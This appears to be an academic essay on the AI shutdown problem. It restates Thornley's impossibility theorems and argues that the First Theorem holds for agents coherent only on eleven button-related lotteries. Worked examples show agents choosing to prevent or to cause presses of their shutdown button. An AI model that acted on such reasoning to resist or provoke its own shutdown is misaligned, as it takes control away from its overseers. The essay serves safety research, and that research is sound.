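# Whether shutdown impossibility theorems need an agent that is rational everywhere or only about its shutdown button

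## The shutdown problem and the language of preference

The shutdown problem in AI safety and decision theory concerns artificial agents that have a shutdown button and are capable enough to interfere with it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, divides it into three demands. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, it should try neither to prevent nor to cause that press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. A machine that does nothing can meet the first two demands. The third makes the problem hard because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying switched on.

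Several results, loosely called impossibility theorems, make the difficulty exact. Each shows that an agent will manipulate its own shutdown button in some situations if it has the preferences that useful work seems to require and its preferences also meet a short list of conditions. Most of these conditions look like minimal good sense. The conditions cover every option the agent could ever face, including those unrelated to shutdown, but the proofs compare only a few options. This raises the question of whether an agent must be rational everywhere for the theorems to apply to it, or only about its button.

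The problem goes back to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The text had been public since October 2014, when MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2014). *Corrigibility* defines its title term as an agent's willingness to let people correct it, which includes not deceiving its programmers and repairing safety devices that break. The paper uses the shutdown button as a small model of corrigibility and sets five requirements for it. Thornley's second demand merges two of them, and Thornley leaves out another, that any new agents the machine builds must also obey the button.

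Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise expected utility, which means they give every outcome a numerical score and pick the action with the highest average score. Suppose the agent gets its ordinary score if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. In an invented example, the ordinary score is expected to be 10, the chance of a press is 0.5, and the agent can cut that chance to 0.1 by giving up 1 point of its ordinary score. With a shutdown reward of 7, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5 if it leaves the button alone and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8 if it interferes, so it interferes. Now suppose the reward is 11 and the agent can give up the same 1 point to raise the chance of a press to 0.9. Its expected score is then 10.8 if it does so and 10.5 if it leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent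 has an incentive to prevent the press when the reward is below some threshold, and to cause it when the reward is above some threshold. The second incentive is also dangerous, because the agent may do damage on purpose to get people to press the button.

Agents of this kind are coherent about everything by construction, because one scoring rule governs all their choices. Thornley's theorems apply to a wider class of agents, and they replace the scoring rule with separate conditions, any of which an agent might satisfy in some situations and violate in others. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for turning records of AI agents at work into tests of how they respond to shutdown, cites both papers.

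### Lives, lotteries and preference

In Thornley's framework, the world is in some state at each time step, and the agent takes an action. A *trajectory* is a full sequence of states and actions, ending at shutdown. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that wrongly thinks its button is disconnected faces a different lottery from the one an engineer would write down. The *mixture* pX + (1 − p)Y is the lottery that yields lottery X with probability p and lottery Y otherwise. A single trajectory counts as a lottery that gives it probability 1, so a condition on all lotteries also covers all trajectories.

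The basic relation is *weak preference*, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Three other relations follow from it.

- *Strict preference*, X ≻ Y: the agent weakly prefers X to Y and doesn't weakly prefer Y to X. Plain "prefers" means this.
- *Indifference*, X ~ Y: the agent weakly prefers each to the other.
- *Preferential gap*, X ∥ Y: the agent weakly prefers neither.

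Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. Slightly improving one option shows which it is. Someone who is indifferent between two identical train tickets will prefer one if it comes with a free coffee. Someone with a gap between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea will prefer the mountains with a free coffee to the mountains without, but will still have no preference between the mountains with coffee and the sea.

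Two papers on the shutdown problem describe machines as having preferences without having to decide whether they have desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains weak preference as what an agent *considers* at least as preferable, which sounds like a judgement. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead treats preference as reliable choice. An agent prefers X to Y if it always takes X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it sometimes takes each. The 2024 paper takes weak preference as a starting point and adds one link to behaviour, namely that an agent never picks an action when it strictly prefers another available one.

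On the behavioural reading, watching an agent choose between two options can't show whether it is indifferent or has a gap, since both produce wavering. An observer has to improve or worsen one of the options and see whether the wavering stops. The 2025 paper makes this test part of the definition of indifference, while in the 2024 paper it is a consequence that depends on Transitivity, which implies that if an agent prefers X⁺ to X and is indifferent between X and Y, it prefers X⁺ to Y.

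The two papers can therefore differ on whether the same behaviour violates Transitivity. Suppose an agent weakly prefers each of X and Y to the other, prefers X⁺ to X, and still wavers between X⁺ and Y. By the earlier definitions, it is indifferent between X and Y and has violated Transitivity. By the later ones, it has a gap and need not have violated Transitivity. This is an inference from the definitions. It matters for any agent whose incoherence is confined to one area, because which condition has failed there can depend on which paper's definitions are used.

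### Four conditions

The theorems and the arguments around them draw on four conditions, each of which begins, in effect, "for all lotteries".

| Condition | In words | In symbols | A violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent has no preferential gaps. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The traveller torn between mountains and sea |
| Transitivity | Weak preferences chain together. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Preferring onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions |
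| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred. | X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for 0 < p < 1 | Allais' paradox, below |
| Option Set Independence | The preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer. | If X ≽ Y given one option set containing both, then X ≽ Y given every such set | Preferring a small coffee to a medium one until a large appears on the menu |

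The pizza toppings come from Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to why circular preferences look irrational. Violations of Independence are less obvious and more common. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case, which *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* presents as a direct challenge to the condition. In the usual version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many take the second. But in both choices, the options differ only in an 11% portion of the probability, where one gives a sure $1 million and the other a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The other 89% gives $1 million in the first choice and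 nothing in the second, whichever option one takes. Independence therefore requires people to take the $1 million option both times or the $5 million gamble both times.

Thornley's First Theorem doesn't need the whole of Independence. It relies mainly on a weaker condition, Better Chances, under which the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one. This is Independence applied to one kind of mixture. If p > q, the mixtures pX + (1 − p)Y and qX + (1 − q)Y both contain X with probability at least q and Y with probability at least 1 − p. They differ only in the remaining probability, p − q, which goes to X in the first and to Y in the second. Independence, with the shared part as Z, then gives the result. An agent could therefore have the Allais preferences over money and still satisfy Better Chances wherever its button is involved.

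Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that Lara Buchak has challenged Independence, Larry Temkin has challenged Transitivity, and Amartya Sen has challenged Option Set Independence. Thorstad then grants Thornley's structural conditions for the sake of argument. Whether a rational agent must satisfy these conditions is a separate question from whether a trained agent does.

### The choice at the button

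The First Theorem is set in a *shutdown-influencing state*, where the agent has three available actions. P is the lottery that follows if someone presses the button, which shuts the agent down at once, and U is the lottery that follows if nobody presses it.

- *Prevent*: the agent tries to stop the press, which then has probability f. The resulting lottery is fP + (1 − f)U.
- *Leave*: the agent doesn't touch the button, and the press has probability g. The lottery is gP + (1 − g)U.
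- *Cause*: the agent tries to bring the press about, which then has probability h. The lottery is hP + (1 − h)U.

The agent's choice changes only the probabilities, which satisfy 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. With f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9, for instance, the agent chooses between a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of P, with the remaining probability on U. Tampering uses no resources, and it doesn't change how the agent's life goes after the button is pressed or left unpressed.

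Writing a single P and a single U is a simplification. Trajectories include past actions, so tampering with the button and then shutting down is strictly a different trajectory from leaving the button alone and then shutting down. Thornley handles this with a condition called Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, under which the agent doesn't mind, in itself, whether it has tampered. This is a *content premise*, a premise about what the agent values. Transitivity and the other conditions in the table are *structural premises*, which constrain only the form of its preferences.

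Thorstad objects that nobody in this setting has asked the agent to stop. The paper's example is a dog that wants to eat something foul it has picked up but drops it when asked. A request can also change what an artificial agent does. An agent that hears an urgent request may conclude that carrying on risks a disaster, or may simply care about doing as people ask. So the theorem doesn't show that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would resist. That seems right, but the objection concerns the agent's beliefs and values and doesn't change the structural premises. An agent that hears the request and comes to prefer P to U, while the other conditions hold, is still within the theorem's scope and will choose Cause. Thorstad doesn't count that as a fault, and drops the ban on causing shutdown from the problem.

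This summary of Thornley's three theorems omits most of their conditions. Under the First Theorem, an agent in a shutdown-influencing state will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U. Under the Second Theorem, if an agent with complete and transitive preferences has no preference between two lotteries, any improvement or worsening of either one creates a preference. An agent that makes fine distinctions among long lives will therefore have many preferences between long lives and short ones. Under the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to give up something now for more later will in some cases also give up something now to prevent or cause a later press of the shutdown button, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

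### Two kinds of partly coherent agent

Thornley concludes that to be sure an agent won't manipulate its button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. This is logically sound, but the conditions range over all lotteries, so one circular preference about pizza toppings is enough to violate Transitivity, and that gives us no reason to trust the agent's off switch. Thornley partly acknowledges this, remarking that it is hard to see how violating Transitivity would keep an agent shutdownable, given the condition's role in the proof. The violation has to involve the right preferences, and we can't learn which those are from the theorems as stated, because an agent that violates a condition anywhere is formally outside their scope.

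An agent could be coherent about its shutdown button and about little else. Its other preferences might be cyclic, incomplete, or dependent on which options are available, while it still satisfies the conditions on the few lotteries that Prevent, Leave and Cause involve. If the proof of the First Theorem uses only those lotteries, the theorem applies to this agent too, and so to many more agents than its wording suggests.

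An agent could instead be coherent in all its ordinary work and violate a condition only where its own shutdown is at stake, perhaps through a preferential gap between shutting down now and shutting down later. Thornley's own proposal is to train something like this, an agent that has no preferences between lives of different lengths. Such an agent might escape the theorems and remain useful, provided that the incoherence blocks the proofs and stays limited to shutdown.

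## What it can mean to be coherent about the button

As Thornley states them, the premises of the shutdown theorems cover more than the button, although the proofs concern only the button. The First Theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent with circular preferences about pizza toppings. To make it apply, someone would have to restate the premises for a smaller set of lotteries and check that the proof uses only lotteries in that set. The resulting theorem would be stronger because it would assume less about the agent.

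Thornley doesn't take that step, and taking it requires first deciding which lotteries are about the button. At least four sets could qualify: the three available actions, the lotteries that a proof compares, the pairs of lives that end at different times, and all lotteries with some chance of shutdown. The choice of set largely determines whether "coherent about the button" means very little, nearly everything, or something in between.

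### The three actions on offer

The smallest candidate is the menu of lotteries that follow from Prevent, Leave and Cause. If an engineer watches the agent choose from this menu once, any choice fits some consistent ranking. An agent that picks Leave may rank Leave highest, or it may be indifferent among all three, since Thornley's link between preference and action only stops an agent from picking an action when it strictly prefers another available one. So requiring coherence in a single choice from a single menu doesn't constrain the agent, and no theorem follows from it. Option Set Independence adds no constraint here either, because it compares what an agent prefers on different menus.

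We can test more by asking about the agent's preferences between each pair of actions. In the earlier example, Prevent, Leave and Cause give the press a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. If we treat P and U as single lotteries, Leave is an even mixture of Prevent and Cause, because a fair coin toss between a 10% chance and a 90% chance amounts to a 50% chance. If the agent satisfies Better Chances on just these three lotteries and prefers Prevent to Cause, or Cause to Prevent, it must rank Leave between them, so it can't prefer Leave to both.

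Thornley doesn't state this result, but it follows directly from Better Chances. It is much weaker than the First Theorem. An agent with no preferences among the three actions satisfies it and might leave the button alone. The First Theorem also assumes a preference between P and U, and the agent can't choose either of those unless it can make the press certain or impossible.

### The lotteries that the proof compares

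The proof set contains the menu plus lotteries that the agent never gets to choose. It includes P, U, and a lottery in which the agent leaves the button alone but the probability of a press is as low as if the agent had tampered with it. No action produces this last lottery, but the proof uses it as an intermediate step between Leave and Prevent.

On the behavioural definition in Thornley's 2025 paper, an agent prefers one lottery to another if it would reliably choose the first when offered both, even if that choice never comes up. An engineer could offer the agent some of these choices, such as whether to shut down now or carry on. The stepping stone is harder to offer. If the agent could select a 10% chance of a press over a 50% chance, its selection would influence the press, and it would no longer be leaving the button alone. Records of what an agent does at its button therefore can't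 fully establish that it is coherent on the proof set. Some of the evidence has to be about how its preferences work in general.

Each shutdown-influencing state also has its own P, U and probabilities, and therefore its own proof set. An agent could be coherent on the set for one state and incoherent on the set for another, for example because one involves a long project and the other a short errand. A claim that an agent is coherent about its button is therefore incomplete without specifying the states it covers.

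Even so, the First Theorem needs only this reading, because a proof's premises have to hold only for the lotteries that appear in it.

### Lives that end at different times

In the 2025 paper, Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of equal length and none between trajectories of different lengths. This suggests a third reading, on which the button-relevant comparisons are all those between lives in which shutdown comes at different times. Shutdown here can mean specifically that the agent receives a signal telling it to switch off. If a car wrecks a robot and the signal arrives at timestep 5 anyway, the robot's life is as long as it would have been without the accident.

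This reading is hard to apply to Transitivity, because it picks out pairs of options and Transitivity connects three. Suppose the agent in Thornley's example, whose goal is to discover facts, is indifferent between a short life with three discoveries and a long life with three, and prefers a long life with four discoveries to a long life with three. Transitivity then implies that it prefers the long life with four to the short life. But this inference relies on a comparison between two long lives, which end at the same time. If we leave that comparison out because it isn't about the timing of shutdown, we can no longer infer that the agent prefers the long life with four discoveries to the short life.

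We could instead include every trajectory that appears in at least one pair of different lengths. That would include all of them, since every trajectory is longer or shorter than some other. So this reading gives us either too little for the Second Theorem or no restriction at all. Better Chances also can't apply to a set of single trajectories, because it concerns mixtures. The reading is useful for describing where a POST-agent's preferential gaps lie, but it doesn't identify a region in which an agent could be coherent.

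### Any chance of shutdown

The broadest reading requires coherence over all lotteries with some chance of shutdown. Taken literally, this excludes nothing, because a trajectory runs until the agent shuts down. A more interesting version covers only lotteries with some chance of shutdown at a particular time, such as in the next minute or next Tuesday. Thornley argues that, for competent agents, this excludes nothing either.

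Thornley calls two lotteries *same-length* if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities themselves differ. Suppose resisting shutdown gives a 1% chance of shutdown at timestep 1 and a 99% chance at timestep 2, while allowing it gives 99% and 1%. Resisting and allowing are then same-length lotteries. Thornley claims that a competent agent only ever chooses between same-length lotteries. The argument for this starts by supposing the opposite.

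1. There is some length that has positive probability if the agent takes one action and zero probability if it takes another.
2. The agent takes the other action, and so gives that length zero probability.
3. The agent updates its beliefs by conditioning on its evidence, which means that it replaces its old probability for a claim with the probability of that claim given the evidence. Conditioning can never raise a probability from zero, so no later evidence can change the agent's mind, not even the voice of God announcing that its life will have exactly that length.
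4. If the agent bets in line with its probabilities, it might then accept a bet on which it loses everything if its life has that length and gains nothing if it doesn't.

An agent like that, Thornley concludes, isn't competent.

If the argument works, it also shows that a competent agent gives positive probability to every possible shutdown time, whichever action it takes. An agent that gave some shutdown time zero probability under every action would be open to the same bet, even though all its options would be same-length.

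Zero probabilities can't always be a mistake. An agent still running at timestep 5 can reasonably give zero probability to having shut down at timestep 2, even though the divine voice and the bet could cause it the same trouble there. But it is hard to think of a case where an agent's own action settles the timing of its shutdown as firmly as the past is settled, because buttons stick, people change their minds, and signals get lost or go out by mistake. This fallibility seems a better reason for Thornley's claim than the bet does.

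Real machines may still fall short of the ideal by giving some possible events zero probability. A computer that stores probabilities in the usual 64-bit format rounds anything below about 10⁻³²⁴ to zero, and an agent could ignore much more likely possibilities and still be very good at its job. The 2024 theorems don't require probabilities to stay strictly between 0 and 1, since Thornley allows the probability of a press to be 0 after Prevent and 1 after Cause. The First Theorem holds with or without those extreme cases.

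If the claim is even roughly true, though, the broadest reading can't separate the button from everything else. When an office assistant orders pizza, there is some chance that someone will switch it off a minute later, whichever topping it picks. An agent that was coherent about every lottery with some chance of shutdown would therefore be coherent about every choice it makes. (Thornley uses the same claim to argue that POST-agents meeting some further conditions would have complete preferences in deployment.) But the claim is only about what agents believe. An agent can give every shutdown time a positive probability and still prefer later ones, or have circular preferences about them.

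### Options that differ in their chances of shutdown

A narrower notion fits the ordinary distinction better. Two options bear on the button when they differ in how likely shutdown is at one or more times. Prevent, Leave and Cause differ only in this respect, while the pizza toppings hardly differ in it, if at all. Three examples that Thornley uses for other purposes show how this notion applies to less obvious cases.

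| Choice | What the options do | Chances of shutdown | About the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit or Invest | Earn the user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later | 1% at timestep 2 and 99% at timestep 3, either way | No |
| Work or Steal | Earn $1 legally, or take $2 illegally | 1% at timestep 2 after working, 99% after stealing | Yes |
| Cross or Wait | A robot crosses a busy road at once, or waits until it is clear | Certain at timestep 5, either way | No |

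Exploit and Invest both carry a chance of early shutdown, so the broadest reading would include them, but choosing between them doesn't change that chance. Stealing counts as a choice about the button even though the agent never touches the button. That seems right, because an agent with strong preferences about when it shuts down has reason to let them affect whether it steals.

In practice the notion needs a threshold, because almost any action changes the probability of shutdown a little. Even a clumsy answer might annoy the person in charge. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. The notion also applies only to pairs of options. Exploit and Invest may each differ from a third option in their chances of shutdown without differing from each other. A chain of preferences that starts and ends with choices about the button can therefore include a comparison that isn't about the button.

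The narrower notion therefore can't replace the proof set. It identifies which choices are about the button, but for the theorem to apply to such a choice, the agent has to be coherent on all the lotteries in the proof set. The set also includes every comparison among those lotteries that the proof needs, whether or not the comparison is about the button.

### Premises about form and premises about content

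An agent can also escape the theorems while staying coherent if it cares about the right things. The premises of the First and Second Theorems therefore need to be sorted into structural and content premises, a classification that isn't Thornley's. The table includes the starting assumptions that Thornley builds into the setting or statement of each theorem.

| Premise | Theorem | Kind |
|---|---|---|
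| Option Set Independence | First and Second | Structural |
| Transitivity | First and Second | Structural |
| Completeness | Second | Structural |
| Better Chances | First | Structural |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | Structural |
| Backward Induction | First | Structural, but about reasoning |
| The agent never picks an action when it strictly prefers another available one | First | Structural, but about action |
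| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | Content |
| The agent prefers U to P, or P to U | First | Content |
| The agent has no preference between X and Y | Second | Content |

Two of the structural premises are new here. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries* means that if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it. An agent indifferent between X and Y is also indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z. *Backward Induction* requires the agent to predict what it would choose at the next timestep and use that prediction to work out what its present actions lead to. This premise counts as structural because agents with quite different goals can all satisfy it, though it isn't really a condition on preferences.

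Thorstad's objection about shutdown requests is similar, because it disputes only the premise of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. An agent that cares about people's wishes will mind having tampered with its button after someone has asked it to shut down. Its preferences may be perfectly coherent, so its escape from the theorem isn't evidence that incoherence helps.

The same goes for an agent trained to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts we could rely on this dislike, because an agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid only the tricks it tried in training, or might find an opportunity attractive enough to outweigh its dislike. Those are good reasons to worry that the content premise will hold, or come close enough, in practice, but they don't affect how widely an agent must be coherent.

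Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is already limited to the button, because it concerns only trajectories that differ in what the agent did in shutdown-influencing states. The starting assumptions about U and P, or X and Y, also cover only particular lotteries, so only the structural premises need narrowing.

### From all lotteries to a few

Most conditions are easy to narrow to a smaller set. If a condition holds for all X, Y and Z in a large set, it holds for all X, Y and Z in any part of that set, so an agent whose preferences are transitive everywhere is transitive on the proof set. Conditions on mixtures work the same way, as long as we apply them only where the mixtures are also in the smaller set. The reverse is not guaranteed. If an agent is coherent on a few lotteries, we can infer little about its coherence on the rest, and a very small set may satisfy a condition only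 because it contains nothing that could violate it.

An agent can violate Transitivity and still satisfy the narrowed premise, because the three options on which it violates Transitivity may all lie outside the proof set, as the pizza toppings do.

Thornley's 2025 paper already restricts conditions in this way. For each trajectory length, it assumes that the agent satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity among lotteries of that length. This is compatible with preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths, because none of these conditions applies across lengths.

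Continuity needs more care because it requires certain mixtures to exist. In its usual form, it requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. The condition can hold among lotteries of a single length, because any mixture of them is also in the set. But it fails in a set containing only X, Y and Z, even if the agent's preferences haven't changed, because those mixtures are not in the set.

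None of the structural premises of the First and Second Theorems asserts that a lottery exists in this way. The Third Theorem differs because it uses a condition that Thornley calls *Minimal Patience*. This condition requires at least one case where the agent would give up something at an earlier timestep for a large enough gain later, and would refuse a small gain now if it led to a large enough loss later. An agent could meet it by being patient with a user's savings, yet be entirely impatient whenever someone might soon press its button. Thornley argues that a useful agent must be patient in many cases, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that some of them involve the button.

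## An agent coherent about the button and incoherent elsewhere

Thornley proves the First Theorem in an appendix for any probabilities f, g and h that fit the setting. With f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9, we can list every lottery in the proof and the premise that connects each one to the next. The list and the narrower theorem it makes possible are not in the paper, but they rest entirely on its proof.

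### Eleven lotteries

The proof needs a separate P and U for each of the three actions, because what the agent did at the button is part of its trajectory. P-Leave is the lottery that follows if the agent leaves the button alone and someone presses it. U-Leave is the lottery that follows if the agent leaves the button alone and nobody presses it. The other four names work the same way. Suppose for now that each of these six lotteries is a single trajectory.

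| Lottery | What it amounts to | Can the agent choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| P-Prevent, P-Leave, P-Cause | Shutting down at once, after each action | No |
| U-Prevent, U-Leave, U-Cause | Staying on, after each action | No |
| 0.1 P-Prevent + 0.9 U-Prevent | Prevent | Yes |
| 0.5 P-Leave + 0.5 U-Leave | Leave | Yes |
| 0.9 P-Cause + 0.1 U-Cause | Cause | Yes |
| 0.1 P-Leave + 0.9 U-Leave | *Low-risk Leave*: the agent doesn't touch the button, but a press is as unlikely as after Prevent | No |
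| 0.9 P-Leave + 0.1 U-Leave | *High-risk Leave*: the agent doesn't touch the button, but a press is as likely as after Cause | No |

That makes eleven lotteries, of which the agent can choose three.

### The proof step by step

Assume that the agent prefers U-Prevent to P-Prevent, so that after tampering it would rather stay on than shut down.

1. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* P-Prevent, P-Leave and P-Cause differ only in what the agent did at the button, so it is indifferent among them. For the same reason, it is indifferent among U-Prevent, U-Leave and U-Cause. This is Thornley's first lemma.
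2. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* To turn Low-risk Leave into Prevent, we move 10% of the probability from P-Leave to P-Prevent and 90% from U-Leave to U-Prevent. Both moves are between lotteries that the agent is indifferent about, so it is indifferent between Low-risk Leave and Prevent. It is likewise indifferent between High-risk Leave and Cause.
3. *Transitivity.* The agent prefers U-Prevent to P-Prevent and is indifferent between P-Prevent and P-Leave, so it prefers U-Prevent to P-Leave. It is also indifferent between U-Leave and U-Prevent, so it prefers U-Leave to P-Leave. This is the second lemma: a preference about the press after one action carries over to the other actions.
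4. *Better Chances.* Low-risk Leave gives a 90% chance of U-Leave, with P-Leave as the alternative. Leave gives a 50% chance and High-risk Leave a 10% chance. The agent therefore prefers Low-risk Leave to both of the others.
5. *Transitivity.* The agent is indifferent between Prevent and Low-risk Leave, and prefers Low-risk Leave to Leave, so it prefers Prevent to Leave. It also prefers Low-risk Leave to High-risk Leave, and is indifferent between High-risk Leave and Cause, so it prefers Prevent to Cause.
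6. *Backward Induction.* The agent works out that its three actions lead to these three mixtures. It never picks an action when it strictly prefers another available one, so it picks Prevent.

Thornley writes out the comparison with Leave and says parallel reasoning covers Cause. The second half of step 5 is one way to write out that reasoning. The argument relies on Option Set Independence throughout. Without it, the agent could prefer Prevent to Leave when those are the only two options but lose that preference when Cause is also available.

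If the agent prefers P to U, step 4 is reversed. The agent then ranks High-risk Leave above Leave and Low-risk Leave, and it chooses Cause. Proving this half requires no further lotteries.

Steps 3 and 5 combine a strict preference with an indifference, but Transitivity as stated covers only weak preferences. Thornley cites a result of Amartya Sen's to cover this case. That result doesn't rely on any lotteries that aren't on the list, so it doesn't prevent us from narrowing the theorem. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z. Transitivity gives X ≽ Z. If Z ≽ X also held, then Y ≽ Z and Z ≽ X would give Y ≽ X, which contradicts the preference for X over Y. So the agent prefers X to Z, and the argument uses only X, Y and Z.

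The proof also uses only one direction of Better Chances, which is an "exactly when" condition. Step 4 goes from a preference between U-Leave and P-Leave to a preference between mixtures of them. The theorem doesn't assume Completeness, so it can still apply to an agent with preferential gaps almost everywhere.

### The restricted theorem

Take any shutdown-influencing state and the eleven lotteries that belong to it. Suppose that the following hold:

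- Among those eleven lotteries, the agent satisfies Transitivity, Better Chances, Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries and Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.
- Its preferences among them don't depend on which of the eleven are on offer.
- In this state, it uses Backward Induction and never picks an action when it strictly prefers another available one.

Then the agent will choose Prevent if it prefers some U to the corresponding P, and Cause if it prefers some P to the corresponding U, whatever its preferences among other lotteries.

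The proof is the one above, unchanged, because each step applies its premise only to lotteries on the list.

With the narrowed conditions, the theorem applies to more agents. Thornley remarks that our confidence that an agent won't try to manipulate its button can be no higher than our confidence that it violates at least one condition. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that an agent has circular preferences about something, but only 20% sure that it violates any of the narrowed conditions in a particular state. If they know that it has a preference about whether the button is pressed in that state, they can be at most 20% confident that it will leave the button alone, compared with 99% under the published theorem.

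Engineers may only want to know whether the agent will choose Leave, and we can rule that out using its preferences over even fewer lotteries. Suppose the agent already prefers U-Leave to P-Leave, so that step 3 is unnecessary. By Better Chances it prefers Low-risk Leave to Leave, and if it is indifferent between Low-risk Leave and Prevent, it prefers Prevent to Leave. This argument uses only five lotteries: U-Leave, P-Leave, Low-risk Leave, Leave and Prevent. (Deriving the indifference from Thornley's premises also requires P-Prevent and U-Prevent, which makes seven, but we could assume it directly, since the two lotteries differ only in whether the agent tampered.) The agent may have no settled attitude to Cause. As long as it still prefers Prevent to Leave when Cause is available, it won't choose Leave.

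The list gets longer when staying on could lead to several futures. If there are three, each U is a lottery over three trajectories, which adds nine trajectories and brings the total to twenty. Step 1 then also needs Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, to get from matching trajectories to the U lotteries that contain them. But the proof compares a future after Prevent only with the same future after Leave or Cause, never with a different future. The proof would therefore still hold if the agent had circular preferences among the three futures, because it applies Transitivity only to the original eleven lotteries.

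### Circular preferences about research topics

Consider an agent whose goal is to discover facts, like the one in Thornley's illustrations. It is working on beetles, but it also has preferences about three unrelated topics. It prefers volcanoes to glaciers, glaciers to rivers, and rivers to volcanoes.

Preferences like these needn't come from a malfunction. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes several ordinary ways to acquire them, most of which involve comparing options on more than one criterion. The simplest is to prefer whichever option wins on most criteria. Suppose the agent ranks the topics like this:

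| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Volcanoes | Glaciers | Rivers |
| Ease | Glaciers | Rivers | Volcanoes |
| Usefulness | Rivers | Volcanoes | Glaciers |

Volcanoes beat glaciers on novelty and usefulness, glaciers beat rivers on novelty and ease, and rivers beat volcanoes on ease and usefulness. Each criterion ranks the three consistently, but following the majority of criteria produces a cycle. Rabinowicz gives a version with a hundred options and a hundred criteria, in which every option loses to the next on ninety-nine criteria.

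The agent violates Transitivity, so the published First Theorem doesn't apply to it. Suppose it reaches a shutdown-influencing state with 4 beetle facts. If it stays on, it will find 2 more and finish with 6, and nobody will ever offer it another topic. It ranks the eleven lotteries by their expected number of facts. Prevent and Low-risk Leave score 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.8, Leave scores 5, and Cause and High-risk Leave score 4.2. Ranking by expected number of facts satisfies every condition on the list, so the restricted theorem applies and the agent chooses Prevent.

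There is no contradiction in describing such an agent. Its preferences are just a record of which lotteries it ranks at least as high as which others, and we can fill in the record for the eleven lotteries in one way and for the three topics in another, with gaps everywhere else. (Whether the cycle could stay so neatly apart if the agent also satisfied Independence across all lotteries is a harder question.)

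The restricted theorem confirms Thornley's doubt that violations of Transitivity like this one could keep an agent shutdownable, because the cycle doesn't change how the agent behaves regarding its shutdown button.

An agent's incoherence might not extend to its button, because shutting down now and carrying on with the same work differ mainly in how many facts the agent ends up with. The criteria therefore have less room to conflict there than in a choice between research topics. This is only a tendency, since an agent that also weighed its running costs and its user's patience could have cyclic preferences about the button as well.

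### What staying on is worth

The beetle agent's cycle is harmless because nobody offers it the three topics. Suppose instead that, if it stays on, it will move to a new project with volcanoes as its assigned topic. Any of the three topics would earn it 2 more facts, so it would finish with 6, as before, unless another agent persuades it to trade some facts for a change of topic.

People have long used trades of this kind to argue that circular preferences are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean who keeps swapping a new professor's contract for one the professor prefers, charging $20 each time, until the professor is back at the first contract and $60 poorer. An agent that satisfies Backward Induction would avoid the simplest version of this loss, a case Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) work through in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In a version with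 research topics, the agent starts with volcanoes and can trade them for rivers, then rivers for glaciers, then glaciers for volcanoes at a small price. It sees that if it took glaciers, it would also accept the last trade and end up paying for volcanoes, which it likes less than rivers, so it trades for rivers and stops there.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then construct a series of offers that does exploit an agent with foresight. A short version has three offers and uses facts in place of money. Assume that a difference of one fact never changes how the agent ranks two topics.

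1. Keep volcanoes, hand over 3 facts, and the offers end.
2. If the agent refuses, it can switch to glaciers for 2 facts.
3. If it refuses again, it can switch to rivers for 1 fact. If it refuses all three offers, it keeps volcanoes for nothing.

The agent reasons backwards from the third and last offer. There it would switch to rivers, because it prefers rivers to volcanoes even if switching means losing a fact. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between glaciers at a loss of 2 facts and rivers at a loss of 1, and it would take glaciers. At the first, it is choosing between volcanoes at a loss of 3 facts and glaciers at a loss of 2, and it takes volcanoes. It has given up 3 facts to keep the topic it already had. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extract a million dollars in the same way.

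At the button, the agent can foresee all this, so by Backward Induction U is now a life with 3 facts. If someone shuts the agent down now, it has 4 facts. Suppose the agent still ranks the lotteries at the button by their expected number of facts. It then prefers P to U, so it chooses Cause.

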